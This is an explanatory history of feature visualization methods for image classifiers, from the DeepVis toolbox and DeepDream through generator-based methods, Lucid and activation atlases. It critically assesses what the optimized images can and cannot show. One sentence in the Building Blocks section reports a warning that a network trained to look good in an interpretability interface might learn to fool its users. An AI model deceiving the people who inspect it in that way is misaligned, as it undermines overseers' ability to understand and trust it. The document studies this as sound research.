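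Yosinski and colleagues considered the third combination the best single choice and used it for most of the images they published. It has no clipping and almost no decay, so blurring was the main regularizer for the images the paper is known for. The clipping operators were more useful for producing a second view of the same unit.

The researchers chose settings by eye to make the pictures recognizable to people. This limits what we can conclude from the images, since people recognize them partly because of that choice. The researchers wrote that one can guess a unit's class from a set of its images in nearly every case, but they did not report a test with people who didn't know the answer. They also picked by hand the examples that illustrate each layer.

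Still, a blur contains no information about beetles, so the coherent structure that spanned more than 100 pixels in some of the optimized beetles must have come from the network. Yosinski and colleagues took this as a sign that the earlier, unrecognizable images resulted from weak regularizers, and that a network that identifies jaguars by their spots has also learned something about their four legs. Three of them had published a less optimistic view six months earlier. The beetles are good evidence that the network had learned some large-scale structure, but they don't show that it needs that structure to classify a beetle. Yosinski and colleagues expected learned models of natural images to bring out more of this structure, and image generators were soon used for that purpose.

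### The toolbox on the screen

The DeepVis toolbox is a program that runs on the user's own computer. Its main window shows a picture from a webcam or a file next to the activations it produces in one layer of the network. The network is nearly identical to AlexNet. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels of 13 by 13 neurons, and the toolbox draws each channel as a small greyscale tile in a 16 by 16 grid. A tile keeps the layout of the input, so a bright spot at its upper left means that the channel is responding to something at the upper left of the picture, and the spot moves when that thing moves.

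When the user selects a tile, the toolbox shows an enlarged view of the channel and, below it, the channel's deconvnet projection for the current picture. The right side shows three blocks of nine images each: images optimized for the channel, the patches of training photographs that activate it most, and deconvnet projections of those patches. The user can guess from these images what the channel detects, then test the guess immediately by holding something up to the camera, covering part of it or turning it around.

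As Yosinski explains in *Deep Visualization Toolbox* (2015), the guide to the code, the program computes activations and backward passes live but loads the three blocks from saved files because they take far too long to make. Finding the top nine images for all units in 1.3 million training photographs took 40 hours. The download contains 1.1 gigabytes of saved images for the standard network. Users can load any other network written for Caffe, a software package of the time, and watch its activations, but they have to generate the saved images themselves. This was true even for GoogLeNet, whose weights were available through the toolbox. The code last changed in January 2020 and depends on a modified version of Caffe.

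### What the toolbox showed

Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 151 of conv5 (conv5_151) responds to faces. ImageNet has no face class, although many of its photographs contain faces. The nine image patches that activate the channel most are all human faces, but with the live view the researchers found that it also responded to cat and lion faces, and that it kept responding when a face changed in size, pose or lighting. They suggest that the network learned to detect faces because a face is useful partial evidence for other classes. They also found detectors for text, flowers, fruit and shoulders, and concluded that single channels in the later convolutional layers often represent recognizable things. They had expected such information to be spread over many channels.

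The evidence that conv5_151 detects faces is a handful of pictures and the experience of people in front of a webcam. Le and colleagues had measured how well their face neuron separated faces from other images, but the DeepVis paper gives no such figure for this channel, so readers can't tell how often it responds to things that aren't faces. The researchers also didn't count how many of the 256 channels had a meaning they could name, though they mention that some did not correspond to any natural part.

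Channel 2 of the same layer is a better example of why it helps to show several views together. Its top nine patches all suggest that it detects dog faces, but it also responded to flowers when the researchers pointed the camera at a scene with a flowered blanket. Someone using only the methods of 2013 would have missed this, because neither the top nine patches nor their deconvnet projections contain any flowers. The optimized images show traces of flowers.

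The researchers noticed this response by chance in a single scene, but the optimized images, which come from a separate procedure, support the same conclusion. However, optimization doesn't reliably reveal such a second preference. Yosinski and colleagues hoped that different random starts would show the range of things a unit responds to. In the later survey, three of them reported that different starts often lead to similar images, and described several techniques for forcing more variety, all with limited success.

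The toolbox also exposed a weakness in the class scores. Most household objects are not in ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a webcam often shows the network a scene that fits none of them. Yosinski and colleagues expected low and steady probabilities in that case. The probabilities were low, but they flickered, often when only the camera's electronic noise had changed. The two layers just before the output were similarly unstable, while the detectors in conv5 were much steadier. The researchers did not measure the flicker or compare cameras, so this too is an anecdote, although recording the scores for a motionless scene would be an easy check.

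## DeepDream and image generators as priors, 2015 to 2017

The DeepVis toolbox used gradient ascent to show what individual units respond to. In June 2015 a team at Google published a variation that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a whole layer already responds to in it. The technique, soon known as DeepDream, made optimized images famous, but it reveals little about any single unit. Over the next two years, researchers tried to make pictures of single units look more natural, and eventually used a second network to generate them. The pictures became almost photographic, but it was harder to tell which parts came from the unit.

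### How DeepDream works

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) expressed the aim as an instruction to the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, some neurons in the chosen layer respond weakly. The computer changes the pixels to strengthen this response, which makes the cloud look more like a bird. After enough rounds, a detailed bird appears.

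The quantity that the computer raises is the sum of the squared activations of all the neurons in the layer:

L(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)²

The gradient of DeepDream's objective, Σ aᵢ², is 2 Σ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x, so each neuron's contribution to the change in the image is weighted by its current activation. Take three neurons that depend on separate pixels and have activations of 2, 1 and 0. If each step raises every activation by 10% of its current value, ten steps give about 5.2, 2.6 and 0, and the gap between the first two grows from 1 to about 2.6. Maximizing a single channel tends to cover the image with one kind of pattern, but DeepDream strengthens different patterns in different places, depending on what the photograph contains there. In Google's examples, towers filled horizons, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

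Google released its code as a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with runnable code, and Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is a copy of it. The standard settings use a middle layer of InceptionV1. Each step has four parts:

1. Shift the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave at one edge come back in at the opposite edge.
2. Calculate the layer's activations and the gradient.
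3. Move the pixels along the gradient, scaled so that the average change is 1.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.
4. Undo the shift and cut off any values outside the scale.

The shifts work against patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, because such a pattern loses its effect when the image moves.

The program takes ten of these steps at each of four image sizes. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, it starts with a copy about 373 pixels wide and then moves up to 522, 731 and 1,024. Each time the size increases, it enlarges the details it has produced so far and adds them to the larger copy of the photograph. A neuron's receptive field covers a fixed number of pixels, so the early steps produce shapes that are large relative to the picture, and the later steps add smaller ones.

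To get an endless stream of images, the user can enlarge the finished picture by about 5%, feed it back in and repeat. The original photograph soon stops affecting the result, and starting from random noise works just as well. Some patterns recur often.

DeepDream images made with ImageNet networks often contain dogs. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) attributes this to the training task, since 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A network trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, produces arches and windows instead. The squared objective probably adds to the effect, because a pattern that excites many neurons at once grows fastest.

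A DeepDream image is evidence about the training data and how complex a layer's patterns are. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers add animals and buildings. But the image mixes hundreds of channels and doesn't show which one produced a dog's ear, for example. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) also distinguishes what is "interesting to the network", as in DeepDream, from what individual neurons do.

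The public was interested in the pictures for their own sake. Two weeks after the first post, the team released the code in *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) and invited people to share their results. Tyka (2016) recalled in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* that artists including Memo Akten and Gene Kogan took it up. Brueck (2016) reported in *Fortune* that the most expensive of 29 works at a San Francisco auction in February 2016 sold for as much as $8,000. According to Gray Area's *Inside Google's First DeepDream Art Show*, the sale raised almost $98,000 for the gallery. Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023.

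### Dumbbells with arms

The June 2015 post also contains images of single classes, generated from random noise instead of a photograph. To make them recognizable, Mordvintsev and colleagues required the images to share some statistics with photographs, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" show dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the weightlifter, and guessed that every dumbbell in its training pictures had an arm holding it.

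The images are good evidence that arms raise the "dumbbell" score. A rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier. A photograph of a weightlifter could not have shown this, just as a photograph of a bird on a branch could not show which of the two the network was responding to.

The optimized dumbbell images are much weaker evidence that the classifier needs the arm. Gradient ascent searches for a very strong response, and an arm can add to the score without being necessary for it. The classifier might still give a high score to a dumbbell lying alone on the floor, and a low score to an arm without a dumbbell. It may not even have had a fault, since an arm is useful evidence if most photographed dumbbells come with arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues presented visualization as a way to correct such "training mishaps", but they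 did not report counting the arms in the training photographs or erasing them from test photographs. Either check would have tested their explanation better than more optimized images could.

### Several images for one unit

A "grocery store" unit has to respond to rows of fruit and also to a shopfront across a car park. Gradient ascent from noise tends to mix such things in one picture, and a different random start often gives much the same mixture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore took their starting points from photographs. For each class, their algorithm does the following:

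1. It runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through a close relative of AlexNet and records the 4,096 activations in fc7, the last layer before the class scores.
2. It compresses each photograph's activations to 50 numbers and then places the photographs on a flat map, using a method called t-SNE that puts similar items close together.
3. It divides the map into ten clusters and averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each one, which gives ten blurry images.
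4. It runs activation maximization from each blurry image, with random shifts and a regularizer that smooths the image but preserves edges.

The ten results for one unit can look very different. For "grocery store" they include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. For "movie theater" they include the seats inside and the façade by day and by night. The network classified some of the "grocery store" images first as "custard apple" or "fig" and second as "grocery store". Real photographs of the class are ambiguous in the same way, since many show little except fruit.

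For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated the unit most. They saw no variety in the first two layers and increasing variety from the third layer up, but they picked the published examples by hand. One unit in fc6, two layers below the class scores, produced a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect something like "underwater", or the clustering may have failed to separate several unrelated preferences. Deconvnet images of the same units did not settle the question.

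The researchers chose the number ten, so the method doesn't measure how many things a unit detects. The averages also supply some of the content, especially the colours and the general layout, but the optimization can change what it starts from. Starting from a single photograph of ostriches, it kept the type of scene but changed the number of birds, and starting from a stuffed pepper, it drew a whole one. When it started from a photograph of a fish on grass with "fishing reel" as the target, it added more fish and no reels, which suggests that fish raise the "fishing reel" score much as arms raise the "dumbbell" score.

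### Searching the inputs of an image generator

All the methods so far change pixels directly. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) instead used an image generator to produce the picture and changed only the generator's input. They called the method deep generator network activation maximization, or DGN-AM.

The generator is a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to reverse part of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet turns a photograph into 4,096 activations in layer fc6, and the generator learned to rebuild the photograph from them. It was trained to match the photograph's pixels and its activations in an intermediate layer. It was also trained to fool a second network, the discriminator, which was learning at the same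 time to tell rebuilt images from real ones. Without the discriminator, such generators produce blurrier images.

With G as the generator and a as the activation of the unit under study, the aim is to find the code

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005

At each step, the generator produces an image from the current code, and the classifier computes the unit's activation for that image. The gradient then passes back through the classifier and the generator to the code, which is updated while both networks' weights stay fixed. After each update, the program limits every number in the code to a range typical of real photographs. The search is limited to images the generator can produce, and changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the image is more likely to stay coherent.

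The results looked far more realistic than earlier optimized images, with natural colours and often a single, complete object. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with the nearest training photographs and found no sign of copying. In 2014, three of them had inferred from fooling images that classifiers largely ignore the overall structure of objects. The group took the complete objects in the new images as evidence against that view.

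That inference needs care, because the choice of generator strongly affected the images' structure. When Nguyen and colleagues used generators that reverse convolutional layers, the images for the same classifier consisted of repeated fragments. An fc6 code represents the whole picture, including how many objects there are and where, while each number in a convolutional code represents a small patch.

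To find out what the generator imposed, they trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained modified copies. The copies were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The generator stayed the same. The images generated for ordinary classes often showed whole objects in realistic colours, while those for modified classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

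This is the best evidence for the method. The generator makes whole objects easy to produce, but it still allows fragments when a unit has learned from cut-up objects. A further experiment supports this. Images for some classes, such as "school bus", showed only fragments or odd views, and only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved those photographs into a separate class and retrained the classifier, the new unit's images showed entire buses.

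Both experiments concern the general appearance of images for class outputs, so they don't show whether a particular item in a picture, such as the grass under a lawn mower, is there because the unit responds to it. The method also drew human and animal faces badly. Its images were worse when the classifier was GoogLeNet and worse still when it was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is even less like CaffeNet. ResNet-50 is a more accurate classifier than GoogLeNet, so its poorer images can't mean that it learned less about the classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch with the generator or the difficulty of passing gradients through so many layers. In either case, one can't use the pictures to compare two networks.

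### A probabilistic account

DGN-AM images of one unit also resembled each other too much. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run gave a close-up against a green background, although photographs of the class vary widely. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated this as a problem of sampling. They wanted images drawn from the whole range that is both realistic and typical of the class, and wrote that range as a product:

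p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images, which serves as the prior, and p(y | x) is the classifier's probability that x belongs to class y. For a chosen class c, each step is

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the image towards natural images in general, the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the ε₃ noise keeps the search from settling on one picture. The formula also covers earlier methods. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero leaves only the classifier's term, which produces fooling images. If p(x) is a bell curve centred on zero, the gradient of its logarithm is proportional to −x, so the ε₁ term shrinks the image slightly at every step. This is the L2 decay used in the DeepVis work, which is equivalent to a very crude model of natural images.

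Nobody can write down p(x) for real photographs, but the formula needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, provides an estimate:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

where R(x) is the cleaned image and σ is the amount of noise used in training. The difference between the cleaned image and the original points towards more probable images.

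This worked poorly on pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues applied it to codes. In their best version, the generator turns the current code into an image, CaffeNet's lower layers turn the image back into a code, and the difference between the two codes gives the direction of the prior's term. The method produced varied images of 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it also worked on hidden units. For channel 196 of conv5, which Yosinski and colleagues had identified as a face detector, it produced human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. Images of this last kind suggest where the label "face detector" is too narrow.

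In practice the method is only loosely a sampler. Nguyen and colleagues left out the step that would correct for sampling errors, and in the best version they set ε₃ to 10⁻¹⁷, which adds almost no noise. The proportions of different images in the output therefore don't reliably reflect the unit's preferences. The equation is more useful for seeing what each term contributes to a picture.

### Realism against faithfulness

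The same equation shows why a more realistic picture can be a less informative one. Nguyen and colleagues argued in the DGN-AM paper that if a synthesized image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. Suppose that 90% of photographed lawn mowers stand on grass. Suppose also that a classifier either ignores grass or gives lawn mowers on grass three times the probability it gives them elsewhere. Multiplying the prior by the classifier's probability gives the share of sampled images that would contain grass:

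| Prior | Classifier ignores grass | Classifier favours grass |
|---|---|---|
| Grass and no grass equally likely | 50% | 75% |
| Grass as common as in photographs | 90% | 96% |

A set of samples would soon reveal the difference with the neutral prior, but with the realistic prior nearly every image contains grass in both cases. The numbers are invented, and they don't apply directly to DGN-AM, which searches for a maximum instead of sampling. But its generator learned from ImageNet photographs, and a code that produces a lawn mower may well produce a lawn too. The arms on Google's dumbbells are more convincing evidence because the constraint on those images was so weak.

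*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a spectrum from optimization without a regularizer to a search through real photographs, in which things can appear together by accident. Image generators fall near the photograph end. Nguyen and colleagues could move along this spectrum by changing a single number, ε₁. A large value made the images generic and less specific to the class.

A strong prior can also hide what a unit responds to. When Nguyen and colleagues attached a captioning network to their generator, it failed to draw good images for "people" and "giraffe", which are not categories in the generator's training set. The generator might therefore produce a misleading image for a unit that responded to giraffes, with no sign that anything was missing. In their 2019 survey, three of the researchers acknowledged that a powerful prior carries a higher risk of misleading images, and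 called for rigorous ways to evaluate them.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by treating a generated image as a hypothesis and testing it on real inputs, as with the captioning network and the erased bird. In another example, from the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues synthesized videos for a network that recognizes human activities, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. The generator could have caused this, since it produces single images. So they shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's classifications hardly changed.

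## The "Feature Visualization" article and the Lucid library, 2017 to 2019

By 2017, the clearest optimized images came from image generators, which could add content of their own. *Feature Visualization* produced clear pictures without a generator by combining several techniques, some already in use. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published it in *Distill*, an online journal with interactive diagrams, and included an appendix with a picture for every channel in InceptionV1's main layers. Their code became Lucid, the library used for most feature visualizations over the next few years.

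### Choosing what to maximize

The computer can raise several different quantities, and each gives a different kind of picture:

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation at one position of one channel | The pattern once, where that neuron can respond to it |
| Channel | Average activation over the whole grid | The pattern repeated across the image |
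| Layer | Sum of squared activations, as in DeepDream | A mixture of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class score | Output for one class before softmax | Things that count as evidence for the class |
| Class probability | Output for one class after softmax | Things that favour the class over its rivals |

Most of the article's images use the channel objective. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by optimizing scores than by optimizing probabilities, as Simonyan and colleagues had in 2013. One possible reason is that optimization can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Olah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent through softmax may also be difficult. But they tried an equivalent form of the probability objective that is normally easier to optimize, and it seemed to work no better, which is slight evidence against their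 suggestion.

### Images that survive shifts, scalings and rotations

Without further measures, fine noise still takes over the image. Yosinski and colleagues had suspected that the network's weights favour fine detail. Olah and colleagues point to the way filters and pooling windows move across the image. InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so the pixels along a row alternate between lying under four filter positions and three. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under 16, 12 or 9 positions. Pixels under more positions tend to receive a larger gradient, which produces a checkerboard, and each pooling step adds another. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say they don't fully understand the noise.

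Their first remedy extends DeepDream's random shifts. At every step, the computer alters the image before the network processes it:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The gradient passes back through these operations to the stored image. The aim is now to maximize the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ.

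A unit with weights 1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels outputs 2 when a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1. Shifting the row by one pixel changes the output to −2, so the average over random shifts is zero. A steady fade from 1 to −1 over 21 pixels gives only 0.1, but it still gives 0.1 after any small shift. The fade therefore has the higher average activation under random shifts, although the stripes can produce a much higher activation in a single position.

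The same trade-off appears in the Lucid tutorial, which optimizes an image for channel 476 of mixed4a, the third of InceptionV1's nine main blocks (mixed3a to mixed5b). After 512 steps, the objective was about 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a strong mixture of shifts, scalings and rotations. These are single runs, but the differences are large. The image that people find easiest to interpret activates the channel much less than the noisy image made without transformations.

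### Preconditioning

The article's main technical contribution is a way of storing the image. Gradient ascent can adjust the strengths of the coarse and fine waves in the image's Fourier transform instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues also multiply each stored number by a scale, large for coarse waves and small for fine ones, to match the balance between them in photographs.

Let x be the list of wave strengths in the image, z the list of stored numbers, and S the matrix of scales, so that

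x = Sz

Write g for the gradient of the activation with respect to x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀg, where Sᵀ is the transpose of S. One step of size ε on z, and its effect on the image, are

z_new = z + ε Sᵀg

x_new = S z_new = x + ε SSᵀg

The scale is therefore applied twice. Suppose the scale is 1 for a coarse wave and 1/10 for a fine wave, the gradient is 1 for both, and ε is 1. The stored numbers change by 1 and 1/10. Converting them back into an image multiplies them by the scales again, so the waves change by 1 and 1/100. Without the scales, both waves would change by 1. The difference comes entirely from the scales, because with plain gradient ascent an unscaled Fourier transform would give the same steps as adjusting pixels.

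Multiplying the gradient by a matrix such as SSᵀ is called preconditioning. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up in *Distill*, points out that this is equivalent to optimizing a different set of variables. The formula is exact for plain gradient ascent, but Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each number according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam roughly cancels one of the two factors in SSᵀ, so the waves in the example would change in a ratio of about 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

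Preconditioning leaves the objective unchanged. As long as no scale is zero, every image can still be represented and produces the same activation, and the peaks stay the same because Sᵀg is zero exactly when g is zero. A penalty on fine detail would move the peaks and suppress sharp edges along with the noise, whereas preconditioning only slows the growth of fine waves. If the gradient in the example stayed at 1, the fine wave would grow by 1 after 100 steps.

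However, the two methods take different paths from the same starting point. Ordinary ascent moves equally along both waves, while preconditioned ascent moves almost entirely along the coarse one. The gradients along the two paths then differ, so the searches can end at different peaks. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there, and changing the variables changes the basins' sizes.

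Colours need separate treatment, because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used them to build another matrix L, with a method called Cholesky decomposition, so that LLᵀ equals the table of correlations. L then plays the part of S. If red and green had a correlation of 0.8, for example,

L = (1, 0; 0.8, 0.6) and LLᵀ = (1, 0.8; 0.8, 1)

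A gradient of 1 for both red and green would change each by 1.8, but a gradient of 1 for red and −1 for green would change them by only 0.2 and −0.2. Brightness would therefore change nine times as fast as the contrast between red and green, which discourages garish colours.

It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads to better peaks. Olah and colleagues saw images keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so ordinary ascent may just be slow. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce fine noise when they used it alone. In the Lucid tutorial, 512 steps on channel 2 of mixed4a raised the objective to about 809 with pixels and 1,191 with scaled waves and decorrelated colours. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, since neither run had necessarily finished, and the article's images took 2,560 steps.

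The method works better on InceptionV1 than on later networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that it fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations one adds, because fine detail eventually gets into the image anyway.

### Several different images for one unit

The 2016 method for finding a unit's different preferences started from clusters of photographs. Olah and colleagues instead optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image, they first calculate a table G of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together:

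G_ij = Σ aᵢ(position) · aⱼ(position), summed over all positions

They treat each table as a long list of numbers and compare the lists for every pair of images p and q:

diversity = −Σ cos(G_p, G_q), summed over all pairs with p ≠ q

The cosine is 1 when two images activate the same combinations of channels in the same proportions. Suppose a layer has two channels. If one image activates only the first and another only the second, the cosine is 0. If both images activate only the first channel, in opposite corners, the cosine is 1, because the sum ignores position. Moving a pattern therefore doesn't count as variety. The table comes from style transfer, which uses it to give one image the style of another.

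A notebook for Lucid optimizes four images together for channel 9 of mixed5a, with a weight of 100 on the diversity term. The article's version of this experiment shows several types of ball. Without the diversity term, the image for channel 143 of mixed4a contains eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards, so fur is a better description. The dataset examples broadly support this and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. For channel 55 of mixed4e, the diverse images show cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious connection.

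The dog fur case is a good use of the method, because the new images corrected a guess and photographs then supported the correction. But Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term can add unrelated things, such as eyes, and can separate images in unnatural ways. For example, a person might want a football in one image and a golf ball in another, but the term does not favour that division. Olah and colleagues also had little understanding of which form of the term works best.

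### Two units in one image

Neurons act together, so Olah and colleagues also optimized images for pairs of neurons. The objective is the dot product h · v, where h is the list of a layer's activations at one position and v is a list of weights. For a single neuron, v has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the sum of two neurons, it has two 1s and zeros elsewhere. Every v is a direction in what the article calls activation space.

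Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic, which suggests that some units combine intuitively. Combining can also require a compromise. In a Lucid notebook, a channel labeled "large fluffy" scored 791 on its own and one labeled "art" scored 1,147, but a single image for both scored a total of 1,273, about two-thirds of the sum of their separate scores. The total doesn't show how much each channel contributed, so one of them could be nearly absent from the image.

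Random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than single units did. Olah and colleagues picked their published examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often random directions look meaningful. They wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist. Their diagrams combine only a few directions, but hundreds interact in a real network. They concluded that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

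A series of images can show the change from one unit to another as the weight gradually shifts between them. The announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows such a series from artistic patterns to lizard eyes. Optimizing each image separately puts the eyes in different places, which makes the series hard to read. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes a solution in which each image is the sum of its own part and a part shared by all the images.

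A small example shows why this works. Suppose gradient descent adjusts two numbers, x and y, to minimize (x² − 1)² and (y² − 1)², which are each lowest at 1 and −1. If x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.1, their first steps are proportional to 1.092 and −0.396, so x ends at 1 and y at −1. Now let x = u + s and y = v + s, where s is shared. The step for s is the sum of the other two, 0.696, so the total step is 1.788 for x and 0.300 for y. Both numbers now move up, and with small steps both end at 1. Adding the shared part leaves the objective unchanged, but more starting points lead to matching answers.

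The same article describes semi-transparent images, which help with single neurons. An ordinary image gives no sign of which parts matter to the neuron, so the new method stores an opacity for each pixel and puts a different random background behind the image at every step. It then maximizes

activation × (1 − average opacity)

If an opaque image gives an activation of 100 and a version with 30% average opacity gives 90, the values are 0 and 63, so optimization favors the second. Areas that barely affect the neuron tend to become transparent.

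### Lucid as software

Google released Lucid in March 2018. It makes new images on request, from a single line of code with a layer's name and a channel number, but it lacks the DeepVis toolbox's webcam view. Users can change three parts independently: the objective, the parametrization (how the program stores the image) and the transformations. They can also add objectives together like numbers, as the notebooks do to optimize two channels at once.

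Lucid also comes with a "model zoo" of trained networks. By version 0.3, it gave access to 27 vision models through the same commands. Notebooks that run in a browser reproduce many of the results of the *Distill* articles, so a reader can change a setting and see the effect. OpenAI later used Lucid to make the images for its Microscope website.

Users can import their own networks into Lucid, but they have to set the right range of pixel values. Some networks take values from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 255, and Lucid's InceptionV1 takes −117 to 138. According to Lucid's import guide, a wrong range is the most common cause of faulty visualizations. The program still produces a picture and gives no error message, so strange images of an unfamiliar network may be the result of a setup mistake.

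### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published the same day as Lucid, combines feature visualization with attribution, because a picture of a unit doesn't show what the unit contributes to a decision.

When InceptionV1 processes a photograph, each layer produces a block of activations. In mixed4d, the block has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 numbers. The article pairs each channel with its feature visualization, so readers see a row of pictures, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur, instead of a list of active channel numbers. Google's researchers call this a semantic dictionary. They prefer pictures to words because several channels detect floppy ears that differ in droopiness, length or surroundings, and a single label would hide those differences.

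Multiplying a channel's activation by the gradient of a class score gives an estimate of the channel's effect on that class. If a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and raising it by 1 would raise the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 2. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so a reader can trace which earlier channels contributed to the floppy-ear channel's activation.

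Even with pictures, hundreds of channels are too many to examine. The article therefore groups them using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative numbers. For mixed4d, the large table has 196 rows (positions) and 528 columns (channels). With six groups, the smaller tables would be 196 by 6 and 6 by 528, or 4,344 numbers in all. Each group combines channels that tend to be active together with a map of where they are active. The computer can optimize an image for a group as it would for any other direction. The groups must be computed separately for each photograph.

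The researchers called their interfaces speculative and said they could be trusted only if each unit has a fairly consistent meaning that its picture shows accurately, and if the attribution makes sense. On the first condition, they had compared images made without a generator with photographs across a range of activations, but they had also found units that respond to unrelated things. They considered attribution between neighbouring layers reliable because the relationship is almost linear, but were less sure about layers far apart. They also changed the gradient of max pooling to reduce noise in their maps of positions. This alters the backward pass, as the deconvnet does, so the maps need their own checks.

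They also warned that a network trained to look good in such an interface might learn to fool the interface's users. They regarded leading people to correct conclusions as the main mark of a trustworthy interface, but they did not report testing whether the interfaces do this.

### Activation atlases

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of a whole layer by collecting combinations of activations from a million training photographs and arranging them on a map. The work was a collaboration between Google and OpenAI.

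For each photograph, the program takes the activations of all channels at one random position away from the edges, giving a list of, for example, 512 numbers. UMAP then places the million lists on a flat map, keeping similar lists close together as far as possible. The program draws a grid over the map, averages the lists in each cell, and optimizes an image for each average. It also labels each cell with the class that its activations support most on average. A notebook for Lucid collects the data for ten layers.

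The images need a slightly different objective. If h is the list of activations that an image produces and v is a cell's average, a large h can score well on h · v even when it points in the wrong direction. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply by a power of the cosine of the angle between them:

(h · v) × cosⁿ(h, v)

Suppose v = (1, 0). On the dot product alone, an image that produces (10, 10) scores 10 and one that produces (8, 0) scores 8. With n = 1, the first scores 7.07 and the second still scores 8.

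In the atlas for layer mixed4c, animal heads occupy one area, followed across the map by fur, legs, ground and water. People appear on the other side, and their skin colour is so uniform that Carter and colleagues suspected the training photographs were the cause. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, but by layer mixed5b they have merged into one picture that supports the class "sandbar".

An average can misrepresent its cell. If half the lists in a cell were (4, 0) and half were (0, 4), the image would show (2, 2), a combination that none of the photographs produced. UMAP makes this less likely by grouping similar lists, but dissimilar lists can still land in the same cell because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a poor grid size can hide important features and that the map depends on the settings. They also tried clustering methods but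 chose the grid partly because its images looked better and were easier to interpret.

### Errors found with the atlas

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes. In the one for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", something round, shiny and metallic appears on the scuba side and also strongly supports "steam locomotive". They inferred that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. In a blog post with the same title as the article, Carter (2019) describes the atlas for "great white shark", which contains the expected water and triangular fins, but also something like a baseball. The network may confuse the red stitching on a ball with a shark's open mouth.

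They tested these ideas on photographs. When they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Another atlas associated noodles with woks, so they added noodles to a picture of a frying pan, but the effect was weaker.

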